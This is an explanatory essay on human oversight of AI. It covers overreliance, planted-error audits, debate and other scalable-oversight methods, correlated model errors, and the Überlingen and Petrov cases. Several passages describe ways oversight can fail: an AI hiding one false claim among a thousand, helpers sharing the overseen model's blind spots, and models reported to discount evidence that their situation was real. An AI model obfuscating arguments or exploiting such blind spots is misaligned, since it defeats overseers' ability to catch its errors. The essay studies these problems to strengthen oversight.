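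When there is no such evidence, Walter would stop relying on the overseer, whereas Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision. Neither answer is right for every case. Removing a useless reviewer from an accurate clot detector saves her time and may spare some patients from her mistakes. But if the welfare agency removed its reviewer, people would still face the same false accusations, so it should stop using the algorithm instead. Stopping could also harm people, though, if officials working alone made even more false accusations. A failed test shows only that the overseer isn't protecting anyone, so the agency still has to find out whether the AI is acceptable without her.

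Walter's simplest test can also miss rare failures. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 5,000 cases has about a 60% chance of containing none. The trial could then show that the human makes ordinary decisions worse without showing whether she would stop a disaster.

### Do people step in when it matters?

An overseer doesn't need to correct every small error if she reliably stops the big ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people stop the big ones. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager and got a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the recommendation, while 184 could adjust it by any amount.

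These 184 people didn't rubber-stamp, since they adjusted 63% of the recommendations. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust anything. They were also less likely to step in when the recommendation was badly wrong:

| Error in the recommendation | Share adjusted | Average size of the adjustment |
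|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 26 percentiles) | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |
| Smaller | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |

The difference in how often people stepped in is small, and a useful check would show a large difference in the opposite direction. Even when people adjusted a large error in the right direction, the average adjustment would have removed less than half of it.

The participants had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and nobody told them how accurate their predictions were. The largest errors were presumably about teenagers whose results were surprising given those facts, such as a student with ambitious plans and a poor score. Nothing on the screen would have distinguished that student from other ambitious students. The experiment is good evidence that people can't pick out the worst errors without information of their own, but it doesn't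 show that a professional with more information would fail too.

Some professionals seem to notice when an algorithm is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of workers who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The calls probably gave them information that the score left out. In another study, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between how often Black and white children's cases went forward was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% with the workers' judgment.

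Studies of judges are less encouraging. Kentucky gave judges bail recommendations based on risk scores. According to Lee and colleagues, judges overrode them to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased the racial gap in detention. When Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, the judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Walter cites the same research as showing that following the algorithm would have considerably reduced imprisonment without reducing public safety. So judges have the authority and willingness to override, but like most of the bail judges described earlier, they often don't override in the right cases.

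Lee and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's score influenced admissions officers at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. When the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

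The officers evidently weren't just admitting whoever had a high score. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the true effect could be as large as one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The study also can't show whether the officers corrected errors, because there is no agreed right answer on whom to admit. They might have weighed the score against the rest of the application and found it uninformative, or they might have ignored it, which would protect them from its errors but also give them no benefit from it.

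### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to keep an overseer's judgment independent is to have her record it before she sees the AI's. The officials who use RisCanvi, a tool in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, see its rating first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether changing the order would help.

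In one study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also rated each case. Its rating was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. One group saw the AI's rating before judging each case. The other group judged each case first, then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change their own.

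| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct both times when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

People who hadn't seen the AI's rating were much more accurate when it was wrong and much less accurate when it was right. This would be expected if the rating influenced people whether or not it was right. Judging before seeing the rating therefore doesn't make people more accurate in general, but it is useful as a safety check because it keeps the AI's errors from influencing their judgment.

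Most of this protection disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right about the third case, but only 32 (43%) were still right after seeing the AI's wrong rating. In the other group, 34% were right at the same stage, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the wrong rating, and more seem to have compromised on "medium".

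A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that people judged more accurately before seeing the AI's errors. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI pointed to guilt, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the AI's rating. The participants in both experiments were laypeople and the AI was wrong a third of the time, so the effect may differ in size for professionals with a better system.

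These results suggest that an organisation should keep a person's first judgment on record and not simply let her revise it. If it differs from the AI's, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer could settle the case. This would be more accurate, according to the analysis by Berger's team.

A second reviewer helps only if she judges cases independently of the first. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second sees the first's approvals and goes along with them, they still catch only 60%. The EDPS calls the independent version a parallel "four-eyes" check and recommends it for fast-paced, safety-critical work.

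The drawback is that a radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's answer saves no reading time. A hospital could ask her to do this for only a random share of scans, which would show how well she does without the AI but wouldn't protect the patients whose scans she reads with it.

### Audits and planted errors

An organisation can also audit the overseer. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine how much people depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge it. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates discussed earlier, this figure doesn't measure how many of the system's errors the officers caught. To measure that, an auditor has to establish the right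 answer for a random sample of cases, including ones that the officers approved.

Estimating the catch rate by audit is slow if the AI is accurate. With an error rate of 2%, an auditor would have to recheck about 1,500 cases to find 30 errors, and would need all 30 for even a rough estimate.

Planting errors is faster. Airports use a technique called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds a fake weapon or other threat to the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable times. The screener has to respond as if it were real, and the software immediately shows her whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping overseers of AI alert. It doesn't say how many more errors overseers catch as a result, so planted errors are better supported as a way to measure a catch rate than as a way to improve it.

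Suppose a hospital adds 50 old scans with known clots to a radiologist's work over a year, each marked as if the AI had found nothing. She finds the clots in 30 of them, or 60%. With only 50 scans, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The hospital can also use the 60% rate to estimate how many real clots she and the AI both missed. If she found 15 real clots that the AI had missed, the AI probably missed about 25 in total, so she missed about 10 of those.

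That estimate is accurate only if the planted clots are as hard to find as real ones. If the hospital uses textbook examples, she will find most of them and the hospital will overestimate how well the check works. The hospital also has to tell her right away which scans were tests, so that nobody treats a patient for a planted clot.

Planted errors may improve a reviewer's attention by making errors less rare. She has little reason to investigate odd-looking outputs when nearly all of them turn out to be right. With planted errors mixed in, investigating them reveals a mistake more often. But she may also become too suspicious and start changing correct outputs, so the hospital should also measure her false override rate by including some old scans that it knows the AI got right.

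Planting errors, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command, can show whether people stop a known kind of failure, but not how they would handle one that nobody has thought of. A random audit might find such a failure if it is common enough and the auditor recognises it. Both methods need someone who knows the right answer. That is easy when the test is an old scan with a confirmed clot, but much harder when no available expert can check the AI's work.

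## When the overseer cannot judge the answer

To diagnose overreliance, researchers have to know that the AI was wrong, and to diagnose algorithm aversion, that it is more accurate than people. Both require correct answers, which usually come from human experts, such as the five specialists in the chest X-ray study. This works well while the experts are clearly better than the AI. Once the AI is better than they are, a disagreement could be the AI's error or the experts', and the AI's score doesn't show which.

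### A panel that is less accurate than the AI

Suppose a panel of experts is right on 95% of yes/no cases, an AI is right on 97%, and their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 cases:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 9,215 | 485 |
| AI wrong | 285 | 15 |

A hospital that treats the panel's answers as the truth will count all 770 disagreements as AI errors and score the AI at 92.3%. The AI is right in 63% of those disagreements.

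The hospital will misjudge its reviewers too. A perfect reviewer would correct every error the AI makes and change nothing else. She would follow the AI in 485 of the 770 disagreements, so the hospital would conclude that she missed 63% of the AI's errors. A reviewer who always thinks like the panel would get a perfect score, even though she would lower accuracy from 97% to 95%. If the hospital trains its staff to do well on this test, it will make their decisions worse.

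If the hospital knows how often the panel is wrong, it can correct the AI's score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *s* be the share of right answers that human checkers mark as right, *a* the share of wrong answers that they also mark as right, and *r* the score they give the AI. The AI's true accuracy is then:

*(r − a) / (s − a)*

Here, the formula gives the AI's overall accuracy as (0.923 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 97%, but it doesn't show which of the 770 disagreements the AI got right. To measure *s* and *a*, the hospital needs some right answers from a better source than the panel.

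The correction can also fail badly if the AI and the panel make the same mistakes, perhaps because the AI learned from similar experts. Suppose their accuracies are the same as before, but the panel is also wrong on half of the AI's 300 errors. Those 150 shared errors never show up as disagreements, so the AI's score rises to 95%. A hospital that still assumes the errors are unrelated will then calculate the AI's true accuracy as 100%.

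Even without knowing the right answers, researchers can sometimes show that an AI is more accurate than the people who label its test cases. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) does this by proving an upper limit on the people's average accuracy and a lower limit on the AI's. The upper limit comes from how often people agree with each other. For example, if two people disagree on 20% of yes/no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The lower limit comes from how often the AI agrees with people's combined answer. This can't work for an AI that copies people's mistakes, since it would agree with them every time without being any more accurate than they are.

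A study's conclusion can change with the standard used to judge answers. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled 50 medical images with and without AI help. They were right 60.4% of the time without AI when judged against the images' original labels, and AI help seemed to improve their accuracy strongly. Radiologists set an independent standard for 27 of the images. Judged against that standard, participants were right 78.4% of the time without AI, and the benefit of AI help was smaller and less consistent. Average accuracy across the two types of image rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with AI help. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from using fewer images in the second.

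Uncertain labels can also hide differences in skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts and AI usually can't score well unless the labels are fairly certain. If the labels were coin tosses, an excellent doctor and someone guessing would both score about 50%.

### Solving a problem and checking a solution

The missing standard matters less when the overseer can solve the task herself. A radiologist reading a scan, for example, can compare her own answer with the AI's. The measures of appropriate reliance described earlier then apply, as long as somebody can eventually establish who was right.

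Sometimes an overseer can't solve a problem but can check a solution. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if an AI suggests 83 and 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer without knowing whether the AI is generally good at arithmetic. Mathematicians can run a proof through a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, and programmers can test whether code does what it should.

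In these cases, the overseer relies on the check instead of the AI. She overrelies on the AI if she accepts its answer without running the check, but she can also trust the check too much. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but she still has to make sure the statement means what she intended. Tests can miss errors too. A program that always returns an empty list will pass a test that checks only whether the output is in alphabetical order.

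She may also carry out the check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If these rates are 10% and 5%, at most 15% of false claims get through one check. Three independent checks would let through at most about 0.3%, but if she misunderstands all three in the same way, the second and third add little.

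Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems they could solve themselves.

The hardest case is when the overseer can neither solve the task nor check a solution. Suppose an AI recommends a plan for a country's water supply over the next 50 years, and no expert can tell whether it is the best one. Officials who follow a bad plan aren't overrelying on the AI, because they couldn't have recognised the error. They can only decide how much to trust the AI in general, based on its record on questions with known answers, and this doesn't check the plan itself. The record may also be a poor guide, because questions with known answers are often easier.

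### Giving people evidence instead of verdicts

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help make people more accurate without making them repeat the AI's mistakes.

Their AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on them. It then picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

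The researchers recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed them different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, on which unaided people had done better than the AI:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
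| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) | 69.8% |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Evidence alone didn't make them less accurate, perhaps because the quotations were useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Offering people a bonus for accuracy didn't stop the reasoning and verdicts from misleading them.

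Another group saw two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of unaided people. This format gave them about twice as much to read as any other, so they may have ignored the text.

Combining the AI with people who saw its evidence gave the study's best accuracy, 91.3%, but that figure may be a little too high. It came from a later round open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on.

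Jain and colleagues could measure overreliance only because they had a standard to compare people's judgments with. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had judged every sentence, and the researchers counted the majority verdict as correct. They expect such standards to become harder to collect as AI improves.

### Questioning an AI that knows more

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had made amplified oversight look easier. People who questioned a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy works well, but only while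 people know things that the AI doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues ran experiments using questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that most participants couldn't answer. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned an OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers the model gave when asked directly. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it got wrong, though not overall.

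In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. Those who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Ten people who did the research without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

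The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. They may have counted anything that supported one of GPT-4's claims as evidence for its conclusion. If so, hiding the verdict until people have looked at the evidence would help, which fits the results of the DeepMind study.

### Debate with human judges

Another method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people with reading comprehension. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read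 a text that the judges couldn't.

More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate can correct people's false beliefs. They asked 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After conversations with a single GPT-4o adviser, which had to argue for a randomly chosen side, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one gave it up about half the time.

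Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, giving more weight to confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These improvements are large, but with only two possible answers, 57.6% isn't much better than guessing.

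The results were less consistent when AI models were the judges. Debate raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but lowered it from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

Both studies compared debate with an adviser that argued for the wrong side half the time. In practice, an AI would normally argue for the answer it rated most likely. If it were right 90% of the time, someone who always followed it would be right more often than the human judges in either study. In mid-2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than a leading AI that could choose its own side. The later study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its adviser couldn't choose its side.

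### Who checks the helper?

An overseer who needs an AI's help to judge another AI has to decide how far to rely on the helper. If she can't judge the helper's work either, she may need a second helper to check the first, which raises the same problem. She could also show algorithm aversion by dismissing a good criticism from the helper, or overreliance by accepting a bad one.

Using a more capable helper may not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. It also describes a study in which debate and three other forms of oversight all succeeded less often as the AI being overseen became stronger.

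The helper doesn't have to be perfect, though, if it makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. Like the second of the two radiologists described earlier, a helper with the same blind spots as the AI will catch far fewer of its errors.

Much of the evidence suggests that AI models have similar blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

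Similar errors greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of forecasts by three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent forecasts:

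*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Three AI forecasts are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three human forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no reliable way to tell which one.

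Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably solve the problem, according to both *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). In the second study, replacing one model's verdicts with those of another set-up gained 10 points when their errors were least alike and 3 points when they were most alike. This result comes from only six set-ups, but it suggests that an organisation should measure how much its models' errors overlap instead of assuming that models from different families make different errors.

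On some tasks, different models make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether AI-produced work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But researchers can measure this overlap only where they know the right answers, and it may differ where they don't.

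Using an AI as the standard causes the same problem as using the expert panel. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever they would have answered differently.

People may be more independent checkers of an AI model than another AI model is. In the study by Shi and colleagues, human errors correlated at 0.41 with AI errors, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models. But AI help can make people less independent, as Gemini's help did in the same study. Showing people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet had a similar effect. On one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the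 time.

Another way to limit reliance on the helper is to break an argument into steps that a person can check. This fails if nobody can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of an AI that falsely claims an enormous number has no factors. The AI divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. If only one of 1,000 claims is false, a person who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of including it. An opposing AI may also be unable to find it, even if it knows that one of the claims must be false. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate the probability that each claim is true, so that it doesn't have to find the false one. The proposal is theoretical and hasn't yet been tested with human judges.

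Splitting questions into smaller ones has helped people with some tasks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions it was unsure about, answer the smaller ones it could, and leave the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions, 25 on questions about long documents and 18 on very hard academic questions, though the samples were small. But in the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers on a set of questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its work rather than adding their own.

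Splitting the questions into smaller ones made no difference on any of the three sets of deception questions that Xu and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about what was said in a conversation, not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

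## Does deferring to a better model conflict with keeping a human check?

If people rarely improve on a better AI, and sometimes can't even judge its answers, it is tempting to conclude that they must either obey it or do without it. The argument goes like this:

1. On any question, people should follow the more accurate source.
2. The AI is more accurate than its overseer.
3. So the overseer should never override the AI.
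4. A person who never overrides the AI checks nothing.
5. So an organisation must give up either deferring to the AI or keeping a human check.

Deferring to a more accurate AI doesn't have to conflict with keeping a human check, mainly because people can check an AI without overriding it case by case. Evidence also supports deferring in individual cases. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, would have made better decisions if they had never overridden the better AI. In practice, though, people who always defer may lose the ability to do anything but defer.

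### Does a better judgment replace your own?

Philosophers disagree about how to treat the opinion of someone who knows more than you. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that you benefit from expert advice only if you let it pre-empt your own assessment of the evidence. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If an authority believes something, she argues, that fact replaces your other reasons for or against believing it. Jennifer Lackey and others think an expert's opinion is evidence, often strong, that you should weigh with everything else you know.

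Zagzebski argues that you are more likely to reach a true belief by deferring than by reasoning for yourself. This is especially plausible if you are bad at weighing evidence. An expert has often considered your reasons already, so if you add them to her opinion, you count them twice, as the radiologists did when they treated the AI's predictions as separate evidence. In the data Berger's team analysed, people who disagreed with the AI would have been right more often if they had ignored their own opinions.

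The case for weighing all the evidence is that your own opinion can tell you how far to trust the expert this time. Take 100 cases for the 90% accurate AI and the 80% accurate doctor from earlier, whose errors are independent:

| | Cases | Chance that the AI is right, if its answer replaces her reasons | Chance that the AI is right, given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 74 | 90% | 97% |
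| They disagree | 26 | 90% | 69% |

The doctor can defer to the AI and still help find its mistakes. If only accuracy matters, she should report the AI's answer every time, whether it replaces her own reasons or she weighs it against her own opinion. But if it replaces her reasons, she has no more cause to worry about one scan than another. If she weighs both opinions, she knows the AI is wrong in nearly a third of the cases where they disagree, so she should show those scans to a colleague.

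*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's position "Hobbesian", after Hobbes, who wanted subjects to hand their judgment over to a sovereign, and argues that it has problematic results. One danger is that the authority turns out to be harmful, which Lackey discusses as the problem of the "predatory expert". Someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no grounds for objecting to such an authority.

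Deference is also harder to justify in public decisions. In *Expert testimony, law and epistemic authority*, Ward (2016) distinguishes strong and weak deference to experts, and argues that only the weak form suits courts or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts. He thinks courts are generally right to avoid the kind of deference Zagzebski describes. A hospital is in a similar position when it has to explain a missed clot to a patient's family, since "the AI is usually right" doesn't explain why anyone believed it about this patient.

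Weighing the AI's answer together with one's own reasons seems right as an account of what the evidence supports. Replacing those reasons with the AI's answer can still be the better rule for someone who weighs evidence badly and knows nothing that the AI doesn't. On either view, people should combine their sources in whatever way gives the best results, even if that sometimes means ignoring their own opinion, rather than just follow the source that is more accurate alone.

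### More accurate at what?

An organisation usually knows that an AI is more accurate because somebody tested it, and the test may not resemble the cases that come later. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 cases are unlike anything in the AI's training:

| | Accuracy on 980 familiar cases | Accuracy on 20 unfamiliar cases | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 97% | 60% | 96.3% |
| Overseer | 85% | 75% | 84.8% |

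The AI is far more accurate overall, but the overseer is better on the unfamiliar cases. If she recognised all 20 and decided them herself, she would add three right answers. But if she also mistook 20 familiar cases for unfamiliar ones, she would lose 2.4 right answers, almost the whole gain. Making an exception for unfamiliar cases is therefore worthwhile only if she is good at recognising them or if errors on them are unusually harmful.

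An AI that performs well on tested tasks may still fail to recognise a change in its circumstances. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that capable models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

An accurate AI may also not share its overseer's aims. Suppose an AI predicts better than any doctor which patients will get worse after leaving hospital, but its developer trained it to recommend whatever keeps costs down. It gives a patient a 30% chance of returning as an emergency and recommends sending him home. A doctor can accept the 30% estimate and reject the recommendation, because the AI's skill at prediction gives her no reason to adopt its priorities. If its aims are bad enough, greater accuracy makes it more dangerous, because it will be better at achieving them.

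### Overriding an AI that reads scans better than you do

An overseer can be right to override an AI even if it is more accurate than she is on every kind of case. She only has to do better with the AI's answer and her own information than the AI does without her.

Suppose an AI that sees only the scan gives a patient a 4% chance of a pulmonary embolism. The patient then tells the radiologist about a long flight and a swollen calf. If that combination is six times as common among patients with a clot as among those without one, the odds rise from 0.04 to 0.25, a probability of 20%. If a missed clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified when the odds are above 0.05. The AI was therefore right to pass the scan based on the image alone, and the radiologist is right to act once she has heard the patient's history. This is true even though she may be much worse than the AI at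 reading scans and there is still an 80% chance that the patient has no clot.

Unequal harms alone justify an override only if the AI's recommendation doesn't account for them. If the hospital knows that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it can lower the AI's threshold, and the radiologist no longer has to correct for the difference. The radiologist's private information is harder to build in, because she may not know what matters until the patient mentions it.

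This doesn't justify most of the overrides described earlier, but an employer could reasonably discourage overrides except when the reviewer can name a relevant fact the AI didn't have.

### Following the AI on every case and still checking it

Someone who never overrides an AI can still audit it, limit what it does and stop it. Suppose a hospital reports the AI's reading of every scan for a month without overriding any, then follows up 400 of the patients, chosen at random. The error rate estimated from testing was 3%, so the hospital expects about 12 errors. If it finds 30, the AI is almost certainly doing worse than in the test, and the hospital can stop using it.

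The audit is consistent with following the more accurate source, because the auditor checks the AI's reading against later test results rather than against her own reading. Those results are better evidence than either reading. She loses this advantage when nobody can establish the right answer, even later.

A limit on an AI can work without anyone judging the individual case. Even if an AI chose insulin doses better than any nurse, a hospital could still cap the dose the AI can give without a doctor's agreement. The cap would delay some correct doses, but it would stop the AI from giving the largest overdoses on its own, including those nobody would have recognised as errors in time.

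Audits still come too late to help a patient whose scan the AI has just misread. The delay matters little if errors are small and frequent, but if a single error could be disastrous, a person may have to decide on the spot whether to trust the AI.

### A mid-air collision and a missile alarm

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It coordinates the two planes, so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence of events:

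| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS signals "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending, but the controller doesn't hear them |
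| 8 | TCAS signals the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that TCAS was signalling a climb, but he had no official role on that flight. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

With hindsight, the pilot in command should have followed TCAS. But neither he nor the controller knew that the Boeing crew had a TCAS instruction to descend. The BFU lists possible reasons for his choice: he expected a lot from air traffic control, he had reservations about TCAS, or he didn't know it well enough to realise that the other plane would normally get the opposite instruction. The Tupolev's manual banned manoeuvring against TCAS, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators counted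 the Tupolev's descent among the immediate causes of the accident but accepted that it was understandable from the pilot's point of view.

This isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion, because the pilot in command was getting opposite instructions from the automated system and the controller, and pilots normally have to obey controllers. The controller also seemed well informed, although he told the crew the other plane was on their right when it was on their left.

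The accident shows when a machine's instruction should replace a person's own reasons. According to the investigation, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the design of TCAS allows for no response to such an instruction except following it. The crews had about half a minute, at night, with the planes closing at more than 360 metres per second. Each instruction also depended on the other crew's response, so a crew that followed TCAS only when it agreed with the instruction would make the system unreliable for the other plane too.

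Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, ignored a machine. He was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning base on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. His job was to report any launch to the Soviet leadership, and he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to Chatham House, he passed the information on as a false alarm, though accounts differ on whether he reported it at all. The alarm was indeed false, caused by sunlight on high clouds.

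Petrov had good reasons at the time. Physics Today reports that he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, and that he doubted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which was more reliable but would take some minutes to pick up incoming missiles, showed nothing unusual.

Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. An alarm is then 100 times as likely to be false as real, even if the system never misses an attack. If half of false alarms but only one real attack in 100 would show so few missiles, the odds that the alarm is false rise to 5,000 to 1. The "highest" rating adds little, because it came from the system whose reliability was in doubt.

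| | The Tupolev's pilot in command | Petrov |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to trust the machine | A ban on manoeuvring against it, in a manual that also put air traffic control first | Little, since the system was new and he doubted it |
| Evidence of his own | The controller's instruction, which came with a wrong position | Knowledge of how an attack would probably begin |
| Chance to wait for better evidence | Almost none | Ground radar within minutes |
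| Effect of ignoring the machine | Broke the coordination with the other plane | Gave his superiors time |

Petrov's decision therefore doesn't count against following a more accurate system, because he had good reason to think this one wasn't accurate. His role may also have been exaggerated. False alarms were fairly common, the Soviet military had procedures for verifying them, and the leadership might have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions before launching.

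Überlingen is equally weak evidence against human checks. The controller was alone, working at two workstations, and maintenance had removed the visual collision warning from his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning in time, about two minutes before the collision, but couldn't get through to him by phone and had no other way to act on it.

### When should a machine defer to a person?

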